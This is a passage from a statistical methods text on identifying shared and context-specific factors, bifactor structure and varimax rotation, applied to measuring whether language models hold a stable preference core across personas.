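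The original model cannot properly represent a partly shared factor, because each factor belongs either to all contexts or to one. *One-step group factor analysis via penalized least squares* (2026) states that, with more than two groups, its conditions rule out factors shared by some pairs of groups. *Bayesian Combinatorial Multi-Study Factor Analysis* (2020) instead allows a factor to belong to any subset of the studies. With five contexts there are 31 such subsets, 25 of which contain more than one context but not all five. It is better to report the contrast together with its subset of contexts, since readers can then see where it occurs and apply their own definition of a core.

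Bortolato and Canale (2026), in *Adaptive Partition Factor Analysis*, also allow a factor to affect only some rows within a study. They compared their method with the combinatorial one on simulated data with three shared and three specific factors. With 45 rows, 60 variables and one partly shared factor, their method found the right numbers, while the combinatorial one found five shared factors and one specific. When each study had its own specific factor instead, both methods got the numbers wrong. Their method found five shared and four specific factors, and the combinatorial one averaged 2.4 shared and 0.6 specific. Small samples can thus produce the wrong number of shared factors even when the population covariances would determine it.

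### Conditions on the loadings

The simplest way to rule out switching is to require that the combined matrix $[\Lambda\ \Gamma_1 \cdots \Gamma_C]$ have full column rank, so that no column is a weighted sum of the others. *Spectral decomposition-assisted multi-study factor analysis* adopts this condition from the 2019 version of De Vito and colleagues' paper. With the numbers of factors fixed, the condition determines the shared covariance $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$. Versions 1, 2 and 4 above violate it because their specific parts contain the same column twice. The three-context example also violates it, because the contrast would appear in both $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$.

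A weaker condition is that no direction is common to *all* the specific parts. The three-context example satisfies it, since one context without the contrast is enough. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE*, use this condition for tables with matched rows, and the items become matched rows once each table is transposed. Their number $\theta$ measures how far the specific parts are from having a common direction. It ranges from 0, where the shared space is not identified, to $1 - 1/C$. In the example, $\theta$ is 1/3, half its maximum of 2/3. Their result identifies the space of the shared factors, but not how much of the variance in that space is shared.

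*High-Dimensional Multi-Study Robust Factor Model for Analyzing RNA Sequencing Data* (2025) requires each column of study-specific loadings to differ between at least two studies. By itself, this condition excludes only exact copies. A factor with loadings of 0.40 in one context and 0.41 in the other would satisfy it, although nearly all of that factor's variance could be assigned to the shared part.

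### The subspace model, and a gap with two contexts

Chandra and colleagues restrict the model instead. They require every specific factor to be a combination of the shared ones, $\Gamma_c = \Lambda A_c$, and the noise to be the same in every context:

$$\Sigma_c = \Lambda\left(I + A_cA_c^{\top}\right)\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

With $q$ shared factors and $q_c$ specific to context $c$, the matrix $A_c$ has $q$ rows and $q_c$ columns. Their lemma states that switching occurs if and only if the column spaces of all the $A_c$ have a direction in common, or every $A_c$ has fewer than $q_c$ independent columns. Their theorem adds that if

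$$q \ge \sum_c q_c$$

and the $A_c$ come from a continuous distribution, switching has probability zero. The reason given is that spaces of such small dimension, chosen at random, almost never overlap.

With two contexts, however, the condition is not sufficient. Suppose there are two shared factors, a taste for maths and a taste for writing, and one specific factor in each context. The table shows two ways to build up the variances of the two tastes and the covariance between them:

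| | Maths variance | Writing variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A:** shared part | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| added in context 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| added in context 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| **Version B:** shared part | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| added in context 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| added in context 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Both versions give totals of 0.41, 0.25 and 0 in context 1, and 0.25, 0.41 and 0 in context 2. In both, $q = 2$, $q_1 + q_2 = 2$, and the two specific factors point in different directions. But the shared tastes are unrelated in version A and correlate at −0.94 in version B. An analyst who settled on version A would report a core of two independent preferences, while one who settled on version B would report a core in which people who like maths nearly always dislike writing.

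The proof of the lemma fails when variance moves both into and out of the shared part. The proof relies on the false assumption that if the specific spaces share no direction, every vector is orthogonal to at least one of them. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span spaces that share no direction, but (1, 1) is orthogonal to neither. A third context removes this particular freedom to move variance if it has one specific factor of its own, in a direction that is not a combination of those of the other two contexts' specific factors. The full-rank condition also excludes the example, because it does not allow specific loadings to be combinations of shared ones.

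The restriction also prevents the model from representing a contrast that is present in two contexts and entirely absent from a third. Every context contains all of $\Lambda$, so all contexts have the same factor space and differ only in how much extra variance they have within it. *Spectral decomposition-assisted multi-study factor analysis* warns that the model may be too restrictive when studies differ substantially.

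### Anchor items

*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) replaces the linear loadings with a neural network and identifies factors by the items they affect. The main condition is that every factor has at least two anchor items. These respond to that factor alone, always rise or always fall with it, and have expected responses that are multiples of each other. Further conditions exclude degenerate cases, such as an item that is linked to a factor but does not respond to it.

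Under these conditions, the data from each context determine which items each factor affects. A factor counts as shared if a factor affecting the same set of items appears in every context, and as context-specific otherwise. The rule compares only these sets, so a factor can count as shared even if its effects on some items differ in size or direction between contexts.

In the three-context example, whether a factor counts as shared depends on the definition. In the first two contexts, the ratings fit a maths factor that affects the three maths tasks and a writing factor that affects the three writing tasks, with a correlation of 0.38 between them. (Moran and Krishnan's proof allows correlated factors.) In the third context, a single factor affects all six tasks. No factor affects the same set of tasks in all three contexts, so nothing is shared under the rule that requires matching sets,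 but willingness is shared under the condition on common directions. Both rules give a definite answer from the same covariances, so researchers who report a shared factor need to state which rule they used.

### Rotation inside the shared part

Even when the data determine $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$, they identify the shared factors only up to rotation, as in an ordinary factor model, because rotating these factors among themselves does not change that product.

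De Vito and colleagues fix the axes by making the loading matrix lower triangular, so the first item may load only on the first factor, the second item only on the first two, and so on. The result depends on the order of the items. In version 3 of the two-context example, the first factor loads 0.72 on the maths tasks and 0.28 on the writing tasks if a maths task comes first, and these loadings swap if a writing task comes first.

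Bortolato and Canale show that specific factors can avoid this problem when each one is active in a different set of contexts, because mixing two of them would put a factor into a context where it does not occur. Their theorem determines such factors up to order and sign, but not the shared factors, which are all active in every context.

### One context as the reference

In Roy and colleagues' perturbed factor model, each group's data fit a common set of loadings after multiplication by a group-specific matrix $Q_c$, so the model has no separate specific factors. To identify these matrices, they set $Q_1$ to the identity, which leaves the first group's data unchanged and makes that group the reference. Liang and colleagues point out that the common covariance is then the reference group's covariance, and the specific covariance of any other group is the difference between its covariance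 and the reference group's.

In the three-context example, the common part contains willingness and the contrast if the first context is the reference, but only willingness if the third is. With the first as the reference, the third context's "specific" covariance also includes a negative variance (−0.16) for each task, which no factor specific to that context could produce. Chandra and colleagues criticise the model for this sensitivity to the choice of the first study.

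We can't use fit to choose the reference group, because a suitable matrix $Q_c$ can turn any covariance matrix into any other. Roy and colleagues analysed eight chemicals in the urine of 2,749 people from five ethnic groups. Their model predicted held-out data with an error of 0.05, against 0.70 for the Bayesian multi-study model. That is a good reason to prefer it for prediction, but it doesn't show that the reference group's covariance is what the groups have in common. In a study of language models, using the condition without a persona as the reference would make the default assistant's pattern the shared core by definition.

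### A hypothetical study of 40 models

Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 models each rate 30 tasks under five personas. Plisiecki and colleagues' data, with 50 models under three prompts, have nearly this form, although their published analysis used principal components. The hypothetical study could check some of the conditions but not others:

| Condition | Can the study check it? |
|---|---|
| More rows than items in each context | Yes: 40 against 30 |
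| Independent rows across contexts | Yes, and it fails, because the same models appear under every persona |
| At least as many shared factors as specific ones in total | Only relative to numbers the analyst has chosen |
| Full column rank of all loadings together | Roughly, from how close the estimated columns are to being dependent |
| No direction common to all specific parts | Roughly, from the averaged projections |
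| Two anchor items per factor | Roughly, from the correlations between items |
| Same result with another reference context | Yes, by repeating the analysis with each persona as the reference |

With one specific factor per persona, the subspace model needs at least five shared factors, and with two per persona it needs at least ten. Chandra and colleagues suggest choosing enough shared factors to explain 95% of the pooled variance, then dividing that number by the number of studies (here, personas) to set the number of specific factors for each. This procedure always satisfies the minimum, so meeting it is not evidence about the models.

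The rough checks are imprecise with only 40 models. Even if the models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.43 would have a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.65. In the three-context example, any two tasks in the third context have a correlation of 0.43, while in the first two contexts the correlation is 0.52 for tasks of the same kind and 0.20 for tasks of different kinds. A single pair of tasks therefore could not distinguish these cases, though averaging over many pairs would help. Moran and Krishnan used 1,000 rows per study in their Gaussian simulations, and even then they encouraged zero loadings through a prior because this worked better than fixing the anchor items directly.

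More personas would help only if the signal in each table were strong enough. Yang and Ma show that the error in the shared space then falls with the square root of the number of tables, but if the signal is weak, part of the error remains however many tables there are. Pooling all 200 rows into one table is not a reliable alternative, because even without noise the leading direction of the combined tables can differ from the true shared one, by 38 degrees in one of Yang and Ma's examples.

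The multi-study model leaves out the most useful check, which is to correlate the models' factor scores between personas. The researchers could do this because the same 40 models appear under all five personas. If a factor had identical loadings under every persona but unrelated scores, the differences between models would have the same structure under each persona, but this would not show that any model keeps its preferences when the persona changes.

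## Fixing the axes by assigning items to factors

An analyst can stop the factors from rotating by fixing some of the loadings at zero. Fixing a task's loading on the second factor at zero, for example, rules out any rotation that would change that loading. The multi-study model arranges its zeros so that the loading matrix is lower-triangular. When the zeros come from a theory about what the items measure, the method is called confirmatory factor analysis.

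### One zero in the four-item example

After the factors are standardised, the example with two maths tasks and two writing tasks needs one more constraint, and setting a single loading to zero provides it. Suppose an analyst calls the first factor the core and requires "prove a theorem" to load only on it. The core is then factor A, the preference for maths. If the analyst instead requires the love story to load only on the core, the core is factor B, the preference for writing.

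Now add a fifth task, explaining a proof in verse, which loads 0.57 on both A and B. Using it as the anchor turns the core into the general factor:

| Item that loads only on the core | Theorem | Equation | Love story | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a love story | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Explain a proof in verse | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Each row gives the four tasks' loadings on the core. All three versions imply the same covariances, so the choice of anchor item determines which preference is called the core.

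The fifth task also removes the need to take the error variances as known, as was done in the original example. Four items give only six correlations, too few to determine the seven free parameters of a two-factor model. With five items there are ten correlations and nine parameters, which in this case is enough to determine the error variances too.

### How many zeros, and where

Cui and Xu work out the smallest sets of zeros that fix the axes up to the sign and order of the factors. Let $A_r$ be the set of items whose loading on factor $r$ is fixed at zero. If the factors are uncorrelated with variance one, $K(K-1)/2$ zeros are enough, provided that the analyst can order the factors so that

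$$|A_r| = r-1 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{rank}\big(\Lambda_{[A_r,\,1:r]}\big) = r-1 \qquad \text{for } r = 2,\dots,K$$

where $\Lambda_{[A_r,\,1:r]}$ contains the loadings of those items on the first $r$ factors. So the first factor needs no zeros, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. The rank condition means that the items with a zero on factor $r$ must have linearly independent loadings on the factors before it. With exactly this many zeros, no other arrangement works.

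The position of the zeros matters as much as their number. Three factors need three zeros, and Cui and Xu give two arrangements of three that fail. In one, item 1 has a zero on factor 1, and item 2 has zeros on factors 2 and 3. These zeros don't distinguish factor 2 from factor 3, so the two can rotate freely into each other. In the other, each of three items has a zero on a different factor. In their example, one other set of axes satisfies the same zeros, so two analysts could report different factors.

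If the factors may correlate, the requirement doubles to $K(K-1)$ zeros. Every factor needs $K-1$ items that do not load on it, and the loadings of those items on the other factors must be linearly independent:

$$|A_r| = K-1 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{rank}\big(\Lambda_{[A_r,\,-r]}\big) = K-1 \qquad \text{for every } r$$

where $-r$ means all columns except the $r$th. For five factors, this makes 20 zeros instead of 10. Extra zeros on one factor cannot make up for a shortage on another.

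Cui and Xu also prove that a factor with its own $K-1$ suitable zeros has its loadings determined up to a scaling, even if the other factors stay unresolved. With five correlated factors, a researcher interested only in the core would need just four tasks known not to depend on it. It may be easier to defend the claim that a task does not depend on the core than the claim that it measures only the core.

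Factors can be identified even if no item measures only one of them. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, show that three factors can be identified when every item loads on two of them, as long as all three pairs occur often enough. For example, if some items measure the core and maths, and others measure the core and writing, the core is the factor the two sets share.

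### A core that loads on everything

Researchers usually want a preference core to affect every item, which leaves no zeros in its column. Leeb (2019), in *A note on identifiability conditions in confirmatory factor analysis*, gives a simple rule for what the data determine in such cases, if the factors may correlate and noise is ignored:

- The data determine a factor's scores, up to their unit, unless some other factor can affect all the items that it affects.
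- They determine a factor's loadings, up to their unit, unless some other factor affects only items that it also affects.

A core that affects everything passes the test for scores, provided that no other factor affects everything too. It fails the test for loadings as soon as there is a narrower factor, such as one for maths. Suppose three maths tasks have these loadings:

| Maths task | Core | Maths factor | Core, rewritten | Maths factor, rewritten |
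|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Solve an equation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Check a calculation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The rewritten version subtracts each context's core score from its maths score. For the theorem, $0.6c + 0.3m = 0.9c + 0.3(m - c)$, and the other tasks work the same way. Each context has the same core score in both versions, but the core raises the theorem more than the calculation in one version and raises all three tasks equally in the other. The data would show which contexts score high on the core, but not what the core favours.

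The usual remedy is to require the core to be uncorrelated with the narrower factors. If $c$ and $m$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $m - c$ correlates with $c$ at −0.71, so this requirement excludes the rewritten version.

### The bifactor model

A bifactor model makes this requirement part of its definition. Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford introduced it in 1937 for mental tests. A general factor affects all items, the items fall into separate blocks, and each block has one group factor of its own. For item $j$ in block $g$,

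$$x_{cj} = \mu_j + a_{j0}\,f_{c0} + a_{jg}\,f_{cg} + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

where $f_{c0}$ is the context's score on the general factor and $f_{cg}$ its score on the group factor. In the standard version, all the factors are uncorrelated.

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability of Bifactor Models*, prove exactly when the covariances determine the loadings. Every block needs at least three items that load on its group factor, and one of two further conditions must hold:

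- At least three blocks contain an item that loads on the general factor.
- Exactly two blocks do, and the analyst can split the items of at least one of them into two sets, each with linearly independent general and group loadings.

Separating the general loadings from the group loadings requires at least four items in a block. Four are nearly always enough, but not if the two sets of loadings are proportional.

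The six-task example from the multi-study model, with three maths tasks and three writing tasks, does not meet these conditions. Two tasks of the same kind have covariance 0.52 there, and two of different kinds have 0.20. If the general factor has the same loading on every task within a block, its two loadings only need to have a product of 0.20:

| General factor on maths | General factor on writing | Maths group factor | Writing group factor |
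|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

The core can therefore be mostly about maths, mostly about writing or evenly balanced. A third block of three tasks would determine which of these it is if the general factor affected all three blocks, for the same reason that a third item determines the loadings in a one-factor model.

The same conditions apply to yes-or-no answers with a normal response curve, as in Thurstone's model. Fang and colleagues' proof does not cover the logistic curve.

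They also prove that if the general factor is allowed to correlate with the group factors, the model is never identified, whatever its loadings. If only the group factors are allowed to correlate with each other, the model can be identified under somewhat stricter conditions. So a bifactor core is uncorrelated with the narrower preferences because the analyst required it to be, and researchers should not report the lack of correlation as a discovery about a language model.

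### The same covariances without a general factor

Schmid and Leiman showed in 1957 how to turn correlated group factors into a general factor plus uncorrelated group factors. Suppose a model's preferences for maths, coding and writing form three factors. Each task loads 0.80 on its own factor and zero on the others. The maths and coding factors correlate at 0.72, maths and writing at 0.45, and coding and writing at 0.40.

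Now suppose that one general factor explains these correlations, and let $\gamma_g$ be its correlation with the factor of block $g$. The formula for three items gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. An item that loads $\lambda_j$ on its own factor then has loadings

$$a_{j0} = \lambda_j\gamma_g \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{jg} = \lambda_j\sqrt{1-\gamma_g^2}$$

| Block | $\gamma_g$ | Loading on the general factor | Loading on the group factor |
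|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Writing | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

One researcher could report three related preferences and no core, and another could report a core that is strongest in maths. Both reports would imply the same covariances.

We can use the data to distinguish the two models if the balance between general and group loadings varies within a block. In the Schmid–Leiman version, the ratio $a_{j0}/a_{jg}$ is the same for every item in a block. If the third maths task instead loads 0.40 on the general factor and 0.69 on the group factor, its covariance with a coding task is 56% of the second maths task's, while its covariance with the first maths task is 83% of the second's. A model with three correlated factors and one factor per item requires these two percentages to be equal, so it no longer fits.

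With four or more blocks, the data can also favour the version without a general factor. Four group factors have six correlations, which a single general factor must reproduce with only four values of $\gamma_g$. If it cannot, the correlated factors still fit but the Schmid–Leiman version does not.

If the loadings are proportional and the group factors are allowed to correlate, the ambiguity returns, because the general factor and the correlations among the group factors explain the same covariances. The general factor could account for all of the covariance between blocks, half of it or none. *A General Theorem and Proof for the Identification of Composed CFA Models* describes a 1994 result by Grayson and Marsh that covers this case. A model is not identified if its loading matrix has linearly dependent columns and the analyst leaves the correlations between the factors unrestricted.

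A bifactor model's good fit is weak evidence for a general factor. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that bifactor models tend to fit better than other confirmatory models whatever the true structure is.

### Letting the data assign items to blocks

The analyst does not have to know the blocks in advance. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2024), in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, turn the requirement that each item load on at most one group factor into equations. For every item $j$ and every pair of group factors $k$ and $k'$,

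$$\lambda_{jk}\,\lambda_{jk'} = 0$$

so at least one of the two loadings must be zero. Their algorithm looks for the best-fitting loadings while penalising violations of these equations more and more heavily until hardly any remain. It can get stuck, so they run it from many random starting points and keep the best solution. A criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters chooses the number of group factors.

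They prove that, given the true covariance matrix, the method recovers the loadings up to sign changes and relabeling of the group factors. This requires the covariances to determine the error variances, and at least two blocks to have linearly independent general and group loadings. One of those blocks must also have at least three items, no two of which have proportional pairs of loadings.

In simulations with 30 items, five blocks and 500 rows, the method assigned every item correctly in 85 of 100 datasets. An earlier method, which rotates the factors and then sets small loadings to zero, did so in 15 with the best of three cut-offs. Few language-model studies have 500 independent rows.

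The method relies on an assumption about the overall pattern instead of a theory about particular items. Researchers can use it to find out that a task belongs with the maths tasks, but they have to assume that a general factor exists and is uncorrelated with the group factors.

### Anchors from wording

Language models may respond to something other than an item's content, which is the most obvious basis for assigning it to a factor. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire that measures five personality traits. About half of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one.

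They modelled model $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ a bias towards high or low answers, and $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones. The wording fixes every loading, so no freedom to rotate remains. The trait pushes the average answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, the share of variance due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$.

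In a sample of 20,993 people, $\rho$ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five traits, so the share due to bias was 9–16%. Among the language models, $\rho$ ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, and the share due to bias was 81–90%. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations without them were still 0.55 to 0.74.

The loadings here show the same general factor and contrast as the four-item example, except that the contrast is between forward and reverse items instead of maths and writing. In this questionnaire, the factor that affects every item equally, which is the obvious candidate for a core, is a habit of giving high or low numbers. Meyer and colleagues compared models rather than contexts, so their percentages do not apply directly to a single model under many prompts. Still, a general factor in ratings is poor evidence of a preference core unless the study included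 reversed items.

### Anchors from instructions

Reverse-keyed items do not correct for the tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model with this tendency will agree that it stays calm and deny that it worries, just as a calm model would. Meyer and colleagues' formula therefore counts social desirability as part of the trait.

An experiment can separate the two. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models 50 invented personas with known scores on the same five traits. Each model answered 60 statements as each persona, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. The researchers estimated the trait scores under both instructions and divided the average change by its standard deviation across personas. Scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction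 for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

These instructions can define an axis. For each statement, the average change in the answers measures the effect of the instruction to impress. These 60 averages are differences between two named conditions, so rotating the factors cannot alter them. An analyst could make one factor's loadings proportional to the averages, call that factor social desirability and look for the core among the other factors. With two uncorrelated factors, this would fix both axes. With five, it would supply four of the ten constraints still needed after standardising, and the other four factors could still rotate among themselves.

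Okada and colleagues assigned each statement to one of the five traits, so social desirability had no factor of its own and could only appear as a change in the trait scores. They also used the same item parameters under both instructions, which assumes that the instruction affects answers only through the traits.

Their data could not show whether the traits or the individual items changed if both were free to do so. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes this problem for two groups that take the same test. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the groups on the trait, $a_j$ the loading of item $j$, and $\gamma_j$ the direct effect of group membership on that item. For any constant $c$, replacing

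$$\beta \to \beta + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma_j \to \gamma_j - a_j c$$

leaves the distribution of the answers unchanged. Knowing that one item with a nonzero loading has no direct effect would fix $c$. To claim that a persona changed a model's core preference, a researcher likewise needs at least one item that the persona can affect only through the core.

An instruction may also change more than one thing. A model told to impress might exaggerate its answers or play a kinder character, and both would raise its agreeableness score. Using several instructions that should affect the same factor for different reasons would help, because their lists of changes should then be proportional.

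Okada and colleagues also tried to remove social desirability instead of measuring it. They paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The factor model predicts such a drop when a factor loads equally on both items. The estimated traits matched the personas' known scores less closely than with ratings, perhaps partly because the paired format collected 30 answers instead of 60.

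Anchor items can also be chosen from earlier studies, but those studies' findings may not hold for a new model. When Meyer and colleagues compared profiles from forward and reverse items, the average bias was 0.48 in open-weight models and 0.23 in proprietary ones. An item that works as an anchor in one model could mostly reflect response bias in another.

### Wrong zeros and surplus zeros

Fixing a loading at zero when its true value is not zero can produce a precise but wrong estimate of the core. Suppose "prove a theorem" loads 0.78 on the maths factor and 0.18 on the writing factor, and the analyst fixes the second loading at zero. This turns the axes by 13 degrees. The love story and the poem, which are unrelated to the preference for maths, now load 0.18 on the core. Collecting more contexts narrows the confidence interval around 0.18, although the true value is zero. The error does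 not worsen the fit, because some rotation always satisfies a single zero.

Qiao and colleagues found the same problem in larger simulations, where they replaced the exact zeros with loadings of up to 0.1. With 30 items, going from 500 to 2,000 rows cut the squared error of the loadings by about two-thirds for the rotation method but by only 30% for the exact method, which was left with about twice the rotation method's error. The exact method still assigned every item to the right block in all 100 of the 2,000-row datasets, so treating small loadings as zero distorted the sizes of the loadings more than the grouping.

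The best reply to this objection is to set more zeros than the minimum, because the data can contradict the extra ones. If the analyst requires both the theorem and the equation to load only on the core, the theorem's covariance with each other task must be the same multiple of the equation's. In the example with the wrong zero, the theorem has a covariance of 0.14 with the love story and the equation has none, so the model does not fit. It would take roughly 190 independent contexts for a correlation of 0.14 to be two standard errors from zero, and the test would not show which of the two zeros was wrong.

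*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports a failure of this kind with real models. The study fitted a five-factor structure from research on students to five language models' answers to a questionnaire about learning. The comparative fit index ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Assigning each of the 44 items to one factor sets 176 loadings to zero, 156 more than are needed to fix the axes of five correlated factors. The overall test of fit has 892 degrees of freedom, though, and the other 736 concern whether five factors are enough. Comparing the fit with that of an unrestricted five-factor model would test the 156 extra zeros separately.

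Surplus zeros can reveal a wrong assignment, but they cannot show which factor should be called the core. In the original four-item example, requiring both maths tasks to load only on the core passes the test perfectly, and so does requiring both writing tasks to do so instead.

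## Fixing the axes from the distribution of scores or from changes across contexts

Fixing loadings at zero requires knowing something about the items. Two other methods fix the axes using information that a single covariance matrix doesn't contain. One uses the shape of the score distribution, and the other uses the fact that factors vary more in some contexts than in others. Both require their own assumptions, some of which researchers can check.

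### Why normal scores point in no direction

Suppose that contexts have scores $f_A$ on a preference for maths and $f_B$ on a preference for writing, and that the two scores are independent and standard normal. Their joint density is

$$p(f_A, f_B) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(f_A^2 + f_B^2)/2}$$

If two factor scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation preserves. A scatter plot of the scores is a round cloud. The general factor and the contrast from the four-item example are therefore as independent as maths and writing, and no statistic could distinguish the two pairs.

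James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that the normal distribution is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, use his theorem to argue that statisticians have been too pessimistic about rotation. Suppose most contexts leave the preferences for maths and writing near their averages, and a few strongly change one or the other. The points then form a cross whose arms lie along the maths and writing axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a general factor and a contrast between the two preferences, and every context with an extreme score on the general factor also has an extreme score on the contrast. These new scores are uncorrelated but not independent, which is evidence for the original axes.

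### Varimax as an estimator

The varimax rule can find the arms of such a cross. Let $U$ be the table of standardised, uncorrelated scores for $n$ rows and $K$ factors, and let $R$ be a rotation. Varimax chooses the $R$ that maximises

$$v(R) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}(UR)_{ck}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}(UR)_{ck}^2\right)^2\right]$$

The second term is the same for every rotation of such scores, so the rule amounts to maximising the average fourth powers. For a score with mean zero and variance one, the average fourth power is the kurtosis. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for most distributions with heavy tails. The table gives the sum over two independent factors for three distributions:

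| Distribution of each score | Kurtosis | Sum on the true axes | Sum after a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 in 90% of contexts, ±3.16 in 5% each | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, the scores give no basis for choosing one set of axes over another. Varimax finds the true axes in the second row, but in the third it picks axes 45 degrees away from them. A study that crossed maths-loving and maths-hating personas with writing-loving and writing-hating ones would produce scores like those in the third row, and varimax would return a general factor and a contrast.

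Rohe and Zeng prove that, with an unlimited number of rows, varimax recovers the true factors, up to sign and order, when the rows are independent draws and the factors are independent with kurtosis above 3. For noisy tables, they also prove that the estimated scores converge to the true ones as the numbers of rows and columns grow together. Any score that equals zero in more than five-sixths of rows has kurtosis above 3, they show, so factors this sparse meet the kurtosis condition. A trait that a prompt either switches on or leaves off fails the condition if it is on in about 21% to 79% of prompts.

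Cui and Xu list varimax among the conventions for choosing a readable version of the loadings, whereas Rohe and Zeng treat it as an estimator of the true axes. Both descriptions can be right, because varimax estimates the true axes if its assumptions hold and otherwise only makes the loadings easier to read.

Independent component analysis relies on the same fact about non-normal variables. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. Its standard theory assumes little or no noise, whereas Rohe and Zeng's theorem does not need that assumption. Some of its methods detect any departure from normality, so they could also handle the two-valued scores in the table. Independent component analysis can still fix the axes if one factor is normal, but it cannot determine the rotation between two normal factors.

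Bing, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, point out that the theory describes the global maximum of the varimax criterion, while ordinary algorithms may stop at a lower local maximum. They propose finding one axis at a time and prove that their method works from suitable starting points. A minimum precaution with the standard routine is to run it from many starts and compare the results.

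### Heavy tails without independence

High kurtosis alone does not fix the axes. Suppose the two scores in each context are independent normal variables with equal variance, both multiplied by a strength that varies across contexts. The scores are uncorrelated and have heavy tails, but their joint distribution is still the same in every direction, so it cannot determine the axes.

This could easily happen with fitted utilities. When a model chooses more consistently under some prompts, all its fitted utilities for those prompts are larger, so every factor score grows by the same multiple. Varimax would still return axes, and high kurtosis on each axis would seem to support them.

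Thurstone advised researchers to plot each pair of factors and look for streaks radiating from the origin before interpreting anything. Rohe and Zeng show such streaks in a table of the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, where varimax aligns them with the axes. A round cloud would be a reason to leave the factors unnamed, even if it had heavy tails.

With few prompts, a streak may consist of a single point. If one villain among sixteen personas scores high on a taste for harm and the other fifteen share the same lower score, the kurtosis is about 14, and varimax will tend to give that persona its own axis. Rohe and Zeng had a similar problem even with their large table, where they discarded 12 of the first 50 components because a few articles dominated them.

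### Whether a few dozen prompts are enough

Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, worked out how many rows varimax needs in the favourable case where the analyst knows the scores exactly apart from the rotation. If the kurtosis stays at a fixed value above 3, the number of rows must grow at least in proportion to $K^2$, and slightly faster growth is sufficient. The number of rows they show to be sufficient also rises as the kurtosis approaches 3.

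$K^2$ is 4 for two factors, 25 for five and 64 for eight, so going from two factors to five raises the required sample size about sixfold. These values are not themselves minimum sample sizes, because the theorem doesn't specify the multiplier.

A direct calculation gives a better idea of the numbers for two factors. If both scores have the same symmetric distribution, with kurtosis $\kappa$ and average sixth power $m_6$, the standard error of the varimax angle in a large sample is, in radians,

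$$\sqrt{\frac{m_6 - \kappa^2}{2n(\kappa-3)^2}}$$

The double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has $\kappa = 6$ and $m_6 = 90$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{3/n}$.

| Independent contexts | Standard error of the angle |
|---|---|
| 16 | 25° |
| 40 | 16° |
| 400 | 5° |

An angle chosen at random would have an error with a standard deviation of 26 degrees, since no angle is more than 45 degrees from a correct one. The formula is too rough at sixteen contexts to take literally, but it suggests that Gilg and colleagues' sixteen conditions would provide very little information about the axes even if all of Rohe and Zeng's assumptions held. A few dozen prompts or models might be enough for two factors with very heavy tails, but are unlikely to be enough for five. Hand-picked personas are not independent draws, however many there are.

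If we rotate the loadings instead, the sample is the items, and a study may have 500 of them. Rohe and Zeng's result is symmetric, so varimax can recover the loadings if they are independent across factors and heavy-tailed across items. This is more promising, although the shape of the loadings' distribution depends on which tasks the researchers included. Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, warn that varimax often places axes through clusters of similar variables that the researchers built into the study. For example, fifty near-identical maths tasks could produce a maths factor.

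The usual version of Rohe and Zeng's method also subtracts the average loading on each factor, so it would remove a core with the same loading on every item, just as pairwise choices do.

### Factors that vary more in one context

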